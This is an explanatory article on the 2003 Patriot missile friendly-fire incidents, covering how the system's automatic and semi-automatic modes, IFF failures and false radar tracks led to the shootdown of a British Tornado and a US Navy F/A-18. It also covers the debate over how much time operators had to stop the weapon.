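# The 2003 Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns and the time operators have to stop an automated weapon

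## How does a Patriot battery decide to fire, and how can its operators stop it?

Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that the US Army began fielding in the early 1980s, at first to shoot down aircraft and later ballistic missiles as well. A radar tracks objects in the air, a computer identifies them and selects which to engage, and a small crew in a truck-mounted shelter supervises. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the computer had misidentified as missiles. Three aircrew died in what the military calls fratricide, the killing of one's own side. The crews had the means to prevent both launches, but a minute or less to recognize that they should. The shootdowns have since been part of a long argument about how much control a person has over a weapon that works faster than people do.

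The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) describes the equipment in detail. GlobalSecurity's index of *Army Field Manuals* lists a successor with the same title from May 2002, so some details of the software and switches may have changed before the war.

### The battery and its crew

A battery, or fire unit, is the smallest Patriot formation that can fight. It has one radar, a control station, a generator truck, a truck carrying radio masts and up to eight launchers. Each launcher holds four PAC-2 missiles or sixteen of the newer PAC-3, which destroys a target by hitting it instead of exploding nearby. The radar is a flat panel that stays still while its beam sweeps electronically across one sector of the sky. It searches, tracks, queries aircraft and guides the battery's missiles. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) says older systems needed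 nine separate radars to do the same work.

During a battle, the control station is the only part of the battery with people in it. It has a crew of three. The tactical control officer and the tactical control assistant, an enlisted soldier, sit at display consoles, and the third person runs the radios. According to a newspaper interview cited in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT student slides, the officer decides what an object is and whether to engage it, and the assistant helps with the information and fires the missile.

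Both operators see the target only as a track, the system's running record of one object the radar has found, which appears on the screen as a symbol. To look into a track, an operator moves a cursor onto the symbol with a small stick and presses a key to select it, which crews call "hooking". The operator can then call up a table of data, display the path the object has flown or send it a new identity query. Each of these takes a little time, and the operator has to pick out the right symbol first.

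This kind of work is supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process and steps in when needed. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, stress that it is very different from operating a weapon in the older sense, because the crew supervise a computer that runs the engagement. They wrote for the Army Research Laboratory, which had examined the 2003 shootdowns at the request of the general commanding Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence.

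### Who holds the authority to fire

A battery normally fights as part of a battalion. The battalion runs the air battle from its own shelter, which is almost identical to the battery's and has two consoles, one for a tactical director and one for an assistant. It can control up to six Patriot batteries over data links. Its computer merges the tracks sent by the batteries, neighbouring battalions and higher commands, and resolves conflicts when two sources give different identities for the same object. It also works out which targets to engage, in what order and with which battery. The U.S. Army limited that last function to targets other than ballistic missiles, which suggests that batteries largely handled ballistic missile engagements themselves.

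Above the battalion stand an air-defence brigade and an air force control centre, and over all of them the commander of the air campaign. That commander governs Patriot fire in two ways. One is to direct it as the battle goes on, by data link or voice. The other is to lay down rules in advance, among them a weapons control status that applies to everyone:

- Under *weapons hold*, a battery fires only in self-defence or on a formal order.
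- Under *weapons tight*, it fires only at targets identified as hostile.
- Under *weapons free*, it may fire at anything not positively identified as a friend.

Who decides to fire depends on the situation. Under Army doctrine, batteries were to expect tight central control when friendly aircraft dominated the sky, expressly to prevent fratricide. But headquarters could not direct every shot in a busy battle, so the doctrine also allowed "management by exception", in which controllers let engagements go ahead and stepped in to prevent prohibited ones. A battery that had lost its data link could carry on with voice contact, and one that had lost all contact could fight alone. The Army also foresaw that batteries sent to stop ballistic missiles might arrive in a new theatre without the battalion shelter. The two people at the consoles would then lack the information that neighbouring radars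 and higher commands might have supplied, and would have to judge from what their own equipment showed them.

A battery may fire in self-defence even under the strictest weapons control status. This exception covers anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions and so directly threaten the battery.

### From radar echo to launch

An engagement begins when the radar detects an object in its sector and starts tracking it. The computer in the control station then calculates the object's position, speed and direction from repeated measurements.

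The computer then classifies the track, inferring what kind of object it is from its speed, height and flight path. A tactical ballistic missile burns its motor only at the start of its flight and then coasts along a high arc, so it comes down fast and steeply. An aeroplane usually flies lower and slower, and it can turn. An anti-radiation missile flies towards a radar. Some of these differences are matters of degree, and an aircraft descending quickly towards a battery moves in some ways like a missile.

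The system separately identifies whose object it is, mainly through IFF (identification friend or foe). An interrogator built into the radar sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should send back the right reply. The computer also takes into account indirect evidence, such as whether the track lies inside a zone that commanders have set aside for friendly aircraft. It then gives the track a label such as friend, unknown or hostile.

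A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, since a transponder can be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. If an aircraft fails to answer and stays "unknown", a battery may fire on it when the weapons control status is weapons free, but not when it is weapons tight.

A wrong classification can also undermine identification. Ballistic missiles carry no transponders, so once the computer has labelled a track as a missile, a crew would expect no reply to the identification query. If an aircraft is mislabelled as a missile, its failure to reply may therefore not prompt the second look it should.

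The computer then works out which tracks are hostile and dangerous and in what order to engage them, and shows the result to the operators. Once an engagement is ordered, whether by a person or automatically, the computer picks a launcher and sends it guidance data and a launch command, and the missile leaves its canister. The battery can fire one missile and check the result, fire several with a set delay between them, or fire two as quickly as possible.

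After launch, the radar picks up the missile and opens a two-way data link with it. In the PAC-2 generation, the control station steers the missile near the target. The missile's receiver then picks up radar energy reflected from the target and sends its measurements to the ground, where the computer calculates corrections and sends them back. This exchange continues until the intercept, so the battery can still call off a PAC-2 missile during its flight.

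### What happens if the operator does nothing

The U.S. Army listed only two modes for engaging a target with Patriot, semi-automatic and automatic. Accounts of automated weapons often add "manual" as a third category, but the Army reserved that word for a way of identifying a target, in which operators assign the label of friend or foe themselves. If a crew does nothing in manual identification, it has not ordered a shot, but the track has no considered label, and the weapons control status and the engagement mode determine what the battery may do about it.

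In semi-automatic mode, the computer detects, tracks, classifies and ranks targets, but the battery fires only if an operator selects a target and gives the command to engage. Because firing requires the operator's consent, people who write about autonomous weapons say that the operator is "in the loop".

In automatic mode, the computer carries the engagement through to launch by itself. The operators watch and can override any engagement it has begun, but the missile launches if nobody acts. The operator thus has a *veto* and is "on the loop". One level up, the battalion's computer has the same choice of modes and can either wait for a command or send engagement orders to the batteries automatically.

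Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who studied supervisory control, described ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces this scale in its study of air defence. Patriot's semi-automatic mode corresponds to level five, at which the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. Its automatic mode corresponds to level six, at which the computer gives the operator "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

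Semi-automatic and automatic modes are next to each other on the scale, and they may feel alike to the operator because the screen, symbols and recommended target are the same. But they have opposite results when the crew is distracted, confused, slow or still unsure when time runs out. In semi-automatic mode, the battery needs the crew's consent to fire, so an enemy missile gets through. In automatic mode, the battery fires at whatever the computer has chosen because the crew hasn't vetoed it.

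Even when a Patriot battery needs an operator's consent to fire, the operator may press the button only because the computer recommends it. Hawley and colleagues reserve the term "positive human control" for firing decisions that rest on conscious problem-solving, and exclude those that come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. By that standard, consenting by reflex is no better than failing to consider a veto. Requiring consent still has one advantage that doesn't depend on vigilance, which is that the battery will not shoot down a friendly aircraft if the crew freezes.

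Crews had a button for each mode, but they were to choose between them according to their unit's standing procedures. By the time a track appears, people have already set the mode, the weapons control status, the defended areas and the zones for friendly aircraft. Some of these settings were decided hours earlier and in another headquarters.

### The controls for stopping an engagement

The console had three override commands that applied to an individual target. Their names are easy to confuse, and they affect a missile already in the air differently.

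| Command | Effect on further launches at that target | Effect on a missile in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Engage hold | Forbids automatic launches | No destruct command |
| Cease fire | Inhibits the engagement | No destruct command; the missile flies on |
| Hold fire | Inhibits the engagement | Orders the missile to destroy itself |

Operators could also switch the whole battery from automatic to semi-automatic, change its status to weapons hold, put launchers on standby or relabel the track as a friend. They could stop the radar transmitting too, but the battery could not then detect anything else in its sector.

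According to the 1997 description, which predates the PAC-3 missile's entry into service, an operator who realised the mistake after launch could still press *hold fire* to destroy the missile. A Patriot missile flies at several times the speed of sound, so against a target 20 kilometres away the operator would have some tens of seconds at most. A flustered operator might first reach for *cease fire*, which does not destroy the missile. The destruct command also helps only if the crew changes its mind, and the launch itself gives them no new information about what the target is. Someone outside the shelter would have to call in with it.

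### The veto window, and why designers accepted it

The veto window is the time between the system showing that it will engage a target and the last moment at which an operator can stop it. It closes at launch with *engage hold* and shortly before impact with *hold fire*. The window opens only when the display gives notice of the engagement, so the operator cannot use the time the radar and computer spend detecting, tracking and classifying the target. Operators also use up part of the window noticing the symbol, forming a doubt, checking it and finding the right button.

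The weapon is built this way because ballistic missiles arrive within minutes. Bertuccelli roughly estimated that it takes 20 seconds to detect the enemy's launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the officer to verify it, check the predicted point of impact and identify the target, and 20 more to choose a launcher and load the missile with data. In total, 50 to 100 seconds pass before a Patriot takes off. Iraq's Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes in all, and the longer-ranged Al Hussein for six or seven.

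A crew has less time to give consent than those figures suggest. The flight times run from the enemy's launch, but the battery's own radar detects the missile only once it has come into range and into the radar's sector, and the interceptor then needs time to reach it. If several missiles arrive together, the officer's minute of checking has to cover all of them. The U.S. Army said that the time for a decision was "very limited" once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile, and it told units to fight such targets in automatic mode, as the designers had intended.

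The possible death tolls also favored firing when in doubt. Bertuccelli compared the thousands of deaths that a missed missile might cause with fewer than ten from shooting down a friendly aircraft. By that comparison, firing is the more humane choice when a track is as likely to be a missile as an aircraft. The argument is much weaker when there are a great many friendly aircraft and very few missiles, because most of the doubtful tracks will then be friendly.

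In both 1991 and 2003, Patriot crews engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring, and Hawley and colleagues count those engagements as successes. They also think that targets approach too fast, and air defence is too complex, to do without heavy automation. In the same passage, they blame misclassified tracks for an "unacceptable number" of fratricides.

Preparing for missiles also increased the risk to aircraft. In the search mode meant for ballistic missiles, the Patriot radar picks up aircraft at shorter range, which leaves less time to identify them. More important, the advice to fight in automatic mode applied to whatever the computer had *classified* as a ballistic missile, so the classification determined how much human checking a target got. An aircraft classified correctly could get the slower treatment, with an IFF query and an officer's decision,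 but one misclassified as a ballistic missile went into the procedure that the Army had designed for targets that leave no time for those checks.

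## What happened in the three incidents of March and April 2003?

The Patriot batteries' job in Iraq was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. The Iraqi air force stayed on the ground throughout the war. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. The crews did not know that they were shooting at aircraft.

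Between the two shootdowns there was a third incident, in which a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar.

The crews had seconds to veto the computer, as these events are often summarised, only if their battery was in automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, they had seconds to consent to a launch, and doing nothing would have spared the aircraft. Whether that summary is accurate therefore depends on what triggered each launch.

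### The Tornado

The fullest official account of any of the three incidents is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). It summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which worked in parallel with US Army investigators. The board had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

The Tornado, a two-seat strike aircraft, was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names its crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator. Ground crew had checked the encrypted IFF before engine start and found it working, and on the way home the crew noted that the IFF switches were in the right positions. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado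 had answered any IFF query during the mission, and it concluded that the equipment had a fault the crew didn't know about.

The Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles aimed at ground troops. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. Without a data link of its own, the crew lacked the wider picture of the air battle. The board thought that with that picture they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

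As the Tornado began its descent, the battery's screen displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery's crew. The battery sent an IFF query and received no answer. The crew launched one missile, a PAC-2 according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). It hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet and instantly killed both men aboard.

The shootdown happened at 23:48 GMT on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. British official documents therefore use 22 March, while most newspapers use 23 March. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) gives 24 March, which is wrong in both time zones.

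Early reports tended to blame the dead aircrew. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Texas television station, recalled that other Patriot soldiers first heard that the aircrew were at fault, and that news reports accused the crew of not switching on their IFF. Government Executive repeated a report that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft. The board found that the navigator had not switched off the IFF, either by accident or on purpose, and that the aircraft had followed the published speeds and heights for its return.

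Riggs's unnamed Army sources also said that the battery's radar had shown an incoming cruise missile. The Ministry of Defence's description of the track as an anti-radiation missile is much better supported. The board could draw on statements from British and American personnel, and the Army's own researchers describe the track the same way.

The published accounts mention no order to fire from above the battery, and the crew didn't need one under the self-defence rules. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

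### A minute to consent

According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew "had about one minute to decide whether to engage". The figure of 60 seconds that appeared in the press in 2004 very probably comes from this rough estimate, though it looks like a measurement. The Ministry did not say when the minute began or how much of it the crew used before firing.

The board also judged that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would probably have been enough, even if the crew hadn't worked out what the object was, but it seemed dangerous because they believed a missile was flying at them.

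The Ministry did not name the firing mode, but its wording strongly suggests semi-automatic. It wrote that the crew launched the missile, that they had a minute to decide whether to engage, and that a delay would probably have saved the aircraft. In automatic mode, hesitation by the crew would not delay the launch. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* likewise describes soldiers who fired on the computer's recommendation.

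Some evidence suggests that the battery that shot down the Tornado may have launched by itself. John Hawley, the psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, blames both on the Army's habit of using automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) also describes a precaution that commanders introduced after the Tornado's loss so that batteries could "remain in automatic engagement mode" without firing. The Defense Science Board called the way crews operated Patriot in the war "largely automatic". But Hawley and the Board were describing general practice, and neither wrote that this battery had launched by itself. The automatic setting may also have covered only some targets, since Hawley describes the batteries in the later F/A-18 case as being in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode".

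The word "autonomous" has added to the confusion. To the board, it meant that the battery was working without a direct connection to its battalion. Flight International (2004) reported that the battery was "operating in autonomous mode" and gave the missing communications equipment as the reason, but the phrase sounds as if the computer fired without anyone's permission. The same ambiguity affects an Army briefing, quoted by Government Executive, that urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units".

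An operator probably gave the command that destroyed the Tornado. The crew had about a minute to consent to firing, and did so because the computer and the missing IFF reply both indicated a threat.

### The F-16

On Monday 24 March, an F-16 pilot flying about 30 miles south of Najaf found that a ground radar was tracking the aircraft. The pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. The date and place come from a Central Command spokesman quoted in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Some press reports give 25 March, the day the command announced the incident.

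About a day after one Patriot crew mistook an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, an American pilot fired a real anti-radiation missile that hit another Patriot battery's radar. Nobody was hurt in the strike.

Accounts differ on whether the battery was about to shoot. The Los Angeles Times reported that it had locked on to the F-16 "in preparation for firing a missile". But Patriot radars routinely track friendly aircraft, so tracking alone doesn't show that a launch was near. The Defense Science Board described the incident as a US aircraft attacking what its pilot believed to be an enemy missile system, and the Air Force also maintained that the pilot hadn't known the radar was a Patriot's.

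Other pilots were less apologetic. A later article on the website Trench Art, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, quotes one F-16 pilot as saying that Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis". Some aircrew had responded by manoeuvring hard, releasing chaff to confuse the radar, and calling the Air Force's airborne controllers to get the battery to break off.

It is much harder to establish what was happening inside the battery. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that it then misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) had given a similar account a few weeks earlier, saying the crew were sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire. Neither named a source. An American official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) said no one was hurt because the radar stood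 some distance from the rest of the battery. A Patriot radar has no crew inside it, so everyone could have survived even if the control station was staffed. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* mentions the F-16's attack and the absence of casualties, but not a crew leaving its post.

If the story is true, the battery was in automatic mode with nobody present to stop it, and the time available for a veto would have made no difference. But the battery didn't fire, and none of these accounts gives a decision time, so the incident can't support the claim that crews had seconds to veto.

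### The F/A-18

Evidence about the second shootdown is less complete. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported on a summary of the investigation's findings that Central Command released in December 2004. Riggs had accompanied the Patriot battalion involved, the 5-52, into the war, but left before the shootdown and relied on unnamed sources for his account of it. Hawley's team had access to documents from the official inquiries, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders was working that night. If so, investigators had to rely heavily on people's memories.

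The battalion already knew that missile symbols could be false. Before the invasion, Riggs was in its operations centre in Kuwait while soldiers watched what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had almost shot down a Navy F-18. Crews also saw many tracks that matched nothing in the sky, and they struggled to tell these from real missiles.

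Hawley writes that after the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby to allow a "second look" before each engagement. The computer could remain in automatic mode, but no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready again. Hawley had written earlier, in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), that some units adopted this practice after both shootdowns. The later account fits the events better, because Riggs's sources described an order to bring the launchers up that night, which would have made no sense if the launchers had already been ready.

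Put together, the accounts give this sequence:

1. Two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, heading back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of them.
2. A Patriot battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre. The centre also designated the track as a missile.
3. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected the same object and also took it for a missile. This was evidently the unit that Riggs calls Echo Battery. Its screen showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position.
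4. The battalion's tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
5. Two missiles left Echo Battery's launchers. The crew had not yet opened the table of track data, which would have shown whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft.
6. A few seconds later the screens showed that the target had been destroyed, and the crews celebrated.

Both interceptors were PAC-3s, according to MIT Technology Review. Hawley thinks the crew never knowingly fired at any aircraft. He believes that radar interference caused the ballistic missile track, which was false, and that the interceptor found no missile where it had been sent and homed in on White's aircraft nearby.

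Official statements date the shootdown to 2 April. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, an entry written by the site's users, puts it at 00:45 local time on 3 April. It was then still 2 April in Greenwich, so the two dates may well refer to the same moment, as the two dates for the Tornado do. Riggs also places the event just after midnight, but on 2 April.

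### An order to get ready that fired the missiles

In the Washington Post's account of the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But in Hawley's version, the tactical director wanted only to prepare for an engagement, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. With a target already selected, making the launchers ready was "tantamount to an order to engage", and the first available launcher fired.

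Riggs's sources had given much the same account thirteen years earlier. They said an officer at the battalion told Echo Battery to bring its launchers up, and that this set off an automated launch. The official summary is consistent with both accounts if it describes the effect of the order and omits the officer's intention. Hawley's account is probably the closest to what happened, because it explains why a battery with its launchers on standby fired as soon as someone readied them.

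On that account, the F/A-18 shootdown is the only one of the three incidents in which a Patriot launched because nobody stopped it. It still differs from the usual picture of a crew watching a countdown. While the launchers were on standby, the battery could not fire, whatever the computer had concluded. The director's order lifted this advance veto, and the missiles launched before Echo Battery's crew could look up the target's speed. The crew may have had a few seconds to press *engage hold*, but the director thought the decision to fire had yet to be made.

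None of the three accounts gives a total decision time. The first battery, the battalion and the second battery took at least some seconds to compare reports, while the launchers were still safe. This gave them a second look of sorts, but the reports agreed with one another, which, according to the official summary, made the people involved "increasingly confident" that they were all watching the same hostile missile.

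Crews also expected to have very little time. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* reports that they had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage an Iraqi FROG-7 rocket. That figure is for a real threat with a short flight time and is not an estimate of the time available on the night White died.

An Army board of inquiry found that there had been enough evidence at the time to stop the engagement while the missiles were in flight, and it faulted the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley considers this finding an obvious case of hindsight bias. The director would first have had to realise that missiles were in the air, and then to doubt within seconds a track that two batteries and the battalion all accepted.

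### The battery that waited

According to Riggs's sources, the other F/A-18 narrowly escaped. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery had been tracking it as an unknown object when its symbol suddenly changed to that of a ballistic missile. The battery received orders to launch, but its officers held off to examine the flight data. They had more time to do this because they were further to the rear.

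This is the best evidence in any of the accounts that a Patriot crew could catch the computer's error, though it rests on unnamed sources. It also suggests that the crew needed time to check the target's speed and path, and a battery that would not fire while they did so. Riggs does not report Alpha Battery's mode. If its launchers were on standby, like those elsewhere in the battalion, its officers could refuse the order by leaving them on standby.

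The following day, Riggs's sources said, Echo Battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the battalion and had the authority to fire on its own, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. They later came to believe the tracks were friendly aircraft.

### Consequences for the crews and the batteries

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

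It is less clear whether anyone was disciplined for the F/A-18 shootdown. Hawley writes that the Army board recommended that a general officer reprimand the tactical director, which Hawley thought unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. In December 2004, a Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that there were no plans to punish anyone and that "no disciplinary action was warranted". This was more than 20 months after the shootdown, partly because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings. Both accounts can be true if the Army didn't follow the board's recommendation, and Hawley does not claim that anyone issued the reprimand. White's father Dennis, a former Air Force pilot, said that he did not hold the soldiers responsible, but Riggs reports that he blamed the Army for failing to warn aircrews that Patriot radars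 were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

After the second shootdown, according to Hawley, the Air Force also withdrew all of the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own specific approval for every shot. Since Echo Battery could apparently still fire on its own the next day, the change probably took effect a little later. Trench Art adds that commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get approval from a higher headquarters, so the new rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. The rule had no further consequences in this war because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for the batteries to shoot at.

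### Eleven engagements

By Hawley's count, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the main combat phase of the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18% were fratricides. The count excludes the F-16 incident because the Patriot battery did not fire. An engagement can involve more than one interceptor, as it did with the F/A-18.

The Army reported that Patriot destroyed all nine of the Iraqi missiles it engaged. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes, based on observations by other sensors, and one probable success. The supporting observations matter because the Army's claims from the 1991 Gulf War had not held up. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Army first claimed 45 interceptions in 47 attempts and later cut its figure to 24, while a congressional study found good evidence for no more than four.

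The 18% is a share of the occasions on which Patriot crews fired, so it is a poor measure of the danger to any one flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. Many of those flights presumably never came within range of a battery, so the risk to the ones that did was higher.

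## Why did the system take friendly aircraft for enemy missiles?

The system probably mistook the Tornado and the F/A-18 for missiles for different reasons. The Tornado's descent matched the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile because that description was very broad. An F/A-18 flying back to its ship moves nothing like a ballistic missile, and the most likely explanation is that radar interference made a nonexistent missile appear on the screens. Investigators published much more about the Tornado, so the explanation of its loss is better supported.

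### How the Tornado matched the rules for a missile

The Patriot computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The Ministry of Defence described its criteria as "very broad" because they covered the many missile models available worldwide. The Ministry did not publish the speeds, heights or angles involved, but it said that the Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent towards Ali Al Salem.

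The British board of inquiry thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, and no Iraqi aircraft were flying, so a track labelled as one was far more likely to be a mistake than it would have been in a war against a working air force. The argument for broad criteria is that the Army may send a Patriot battery anywhere, and if the criteria are too narrow, the computer may miss an unfamiliar missile that is about to destroy the radar.

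There were so many friendly flights that even a rare error was dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that the computer gives one friendly sortie in 10,000 a lasting missile label. Over 41,000 sorties, it would show about four false missiles. Patriots engaged nine real missiles in the war, so nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screens would be friendly aircraft, even though the computer was right about 99.99% of the sorties. In a war with hundreds of incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft, the same computer would almost always be right when it showed a missile.

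Decisions about flight procedures and the rules of engagement also removed chances to avoid the error. The Tornado flew at the published speeds and heights, but the planners who wrote the return procedures had not accounted for the positions and range of the Patriot batteries. The board thought the aircraft might have taken a different route if they had. The rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles also lacked a safeguard strong enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

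### The IFF failures

According to the board, an encrypted IFF reply from the Tornado would have prevented both the missile classification and the engagement. A silent transponder therefore removed the evidence that the aircraft was friendly and also made the system more likely to classify it as a missile.

Two of the five IFF modes mattered that night, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked throughout the engagement, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board suspected that the battery had trouble getting them because it had no direct voice or data link to its battalion.

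The Tornado's ground crew had tested only Mode 4 of its IFF before the flight, as the procedures required. A British Rapier missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft reported no fault either. The board thought a power supply failure was the most likely reason the IFF later did not respond, and investigators found that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit. The crew could use the procedures for flying home without IFF only if they knew it had failed. The board found the instructions on IFF failure misleading.

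How much the missing Mode 1 codes mattered is unclear. The board counted their absence as a contributory factor because it made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft could not have answered a Mode 1 query even with the codes. The codes could have saved the aircraft only if the fault left Mode 1 working, and whether it did is not clear from the published summary. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee gives the length of the investigation as 12 months. The investigators had to wait for the defence research company QinetiQ to study the IFF, and they had difficulty getting American technical data in a format British systems could use.

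American and British officials explained the misidentification differently. US Central Command attributed it to the aircraft's transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame", and the board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The British account is more convincing because transponders fail in every air force, and a battery that treats the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile can shoot down a friendly aircraft over an ordinary fault. The head of RAF Strike Command acted on the British part of the problem by asking for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

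There is much less evidence about IFF in the F/A-18's case. Neither Riggs nor The Washington Post reported whether Nathan White's transponder was working. A working transponder may have made little difference, since nobody would expect an IFF reply from a target identified as a ballistic missile.

IFF was also unreliable across the whole force. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war. The board reasoned that with 41,000 flights and about 60 Patriot batteries, there could have been millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone. An Army briefing that Government Executive obtained gives one reason Mode 4 performed poorly. In earlier tests and exercises, so many systems had queried the aircraft that the aircraft's transponders became overloaded and jammed.

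The Board added that the poor performance was "not exactly a surprise", since many training exercises had already shown it. It was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* repeated an explanation from Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, that the Pentagon had never considered IFF as important a purchase as large, visible weapons.

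### The F/A-18 and the false missile tracks

Broad criteria do not explain the second shootdown well. A descending aircraft can resemble some anti-radiation missiles, but a ballistic missile follows a high arc, and Riggs said the Iraqi ones flew at up to three times the speed of sound. Central Command's summary, as the Washington Post reported it, did not explain how the operators confused an aircraft with a ballistic missile. In *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Coyle told Boese that the radar was excellent and should be able to distinguish them, but was less sure that the software used the radar's measurements properly.

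Hawley, the Army's researcher, described the error in two ways. In 2007 Hawley wrote that the system misclassified White's F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which suggests that it detected a real aircraft and mislabeled it. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the system had reported a false track, "later attributable to radar electromagnetic interference". In that account, White's aircraft was nearby but was never mislabeled.

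The later version fits better with what crews had been seeing for weeks. Soldiers told Riggs that they had never seen such "ghost" missiles before they came to Kuwait. Riggs counted hundreds of false tracks in the war, and CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* quoted an Army report of "spurious" ballistic missiles at various Patriot sites "throughout the theater". The computers usually, but not always, corrected these mistakes themselves.

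According to Riggs's sources, the battalion's screens on the night White died showed the missile and a second object, which the system labelled unknown. If the second object was White's aircraft, the missile must have been something else. But the second object could equally have been the other F/A-18, which Alpha Battery was tracking as unknown at about that time.

### Postol's hypothesis

Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist known for showing how poorly Patriot had performed in 1991, proposed in April 2004 that the false missiles came from Patriot radars interfering with one another. A year earlier, he had suspected the way the system interpreted IFF signals, the Los Angeles Times reported. As MIT Technology Review later described the newer idea, batteries stood close together, so some may have picked up radar signals from others. Their computers could have turned these signals into false targets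 and then matched them with real aircraft nearby.

A simplified example shows how a small mismatch in timing between neighbouring radars could look like a missile. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If the echo returns after *t* seconds, the distance is *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. Suppose a pulse from a neighbouring radar arrives 100 microseconds after the first radar has sent its own. If the computer takes that pulse for an echo, it will place an object 15 kilometres away, even if nothing is there. If the stray pulses then arrive 5 microseconds earlier each second, the object will seem to approach at 750 metres per second, more than twice the speed of sound. These numbers are invented, and a real Patriot's signals are much more complicated.

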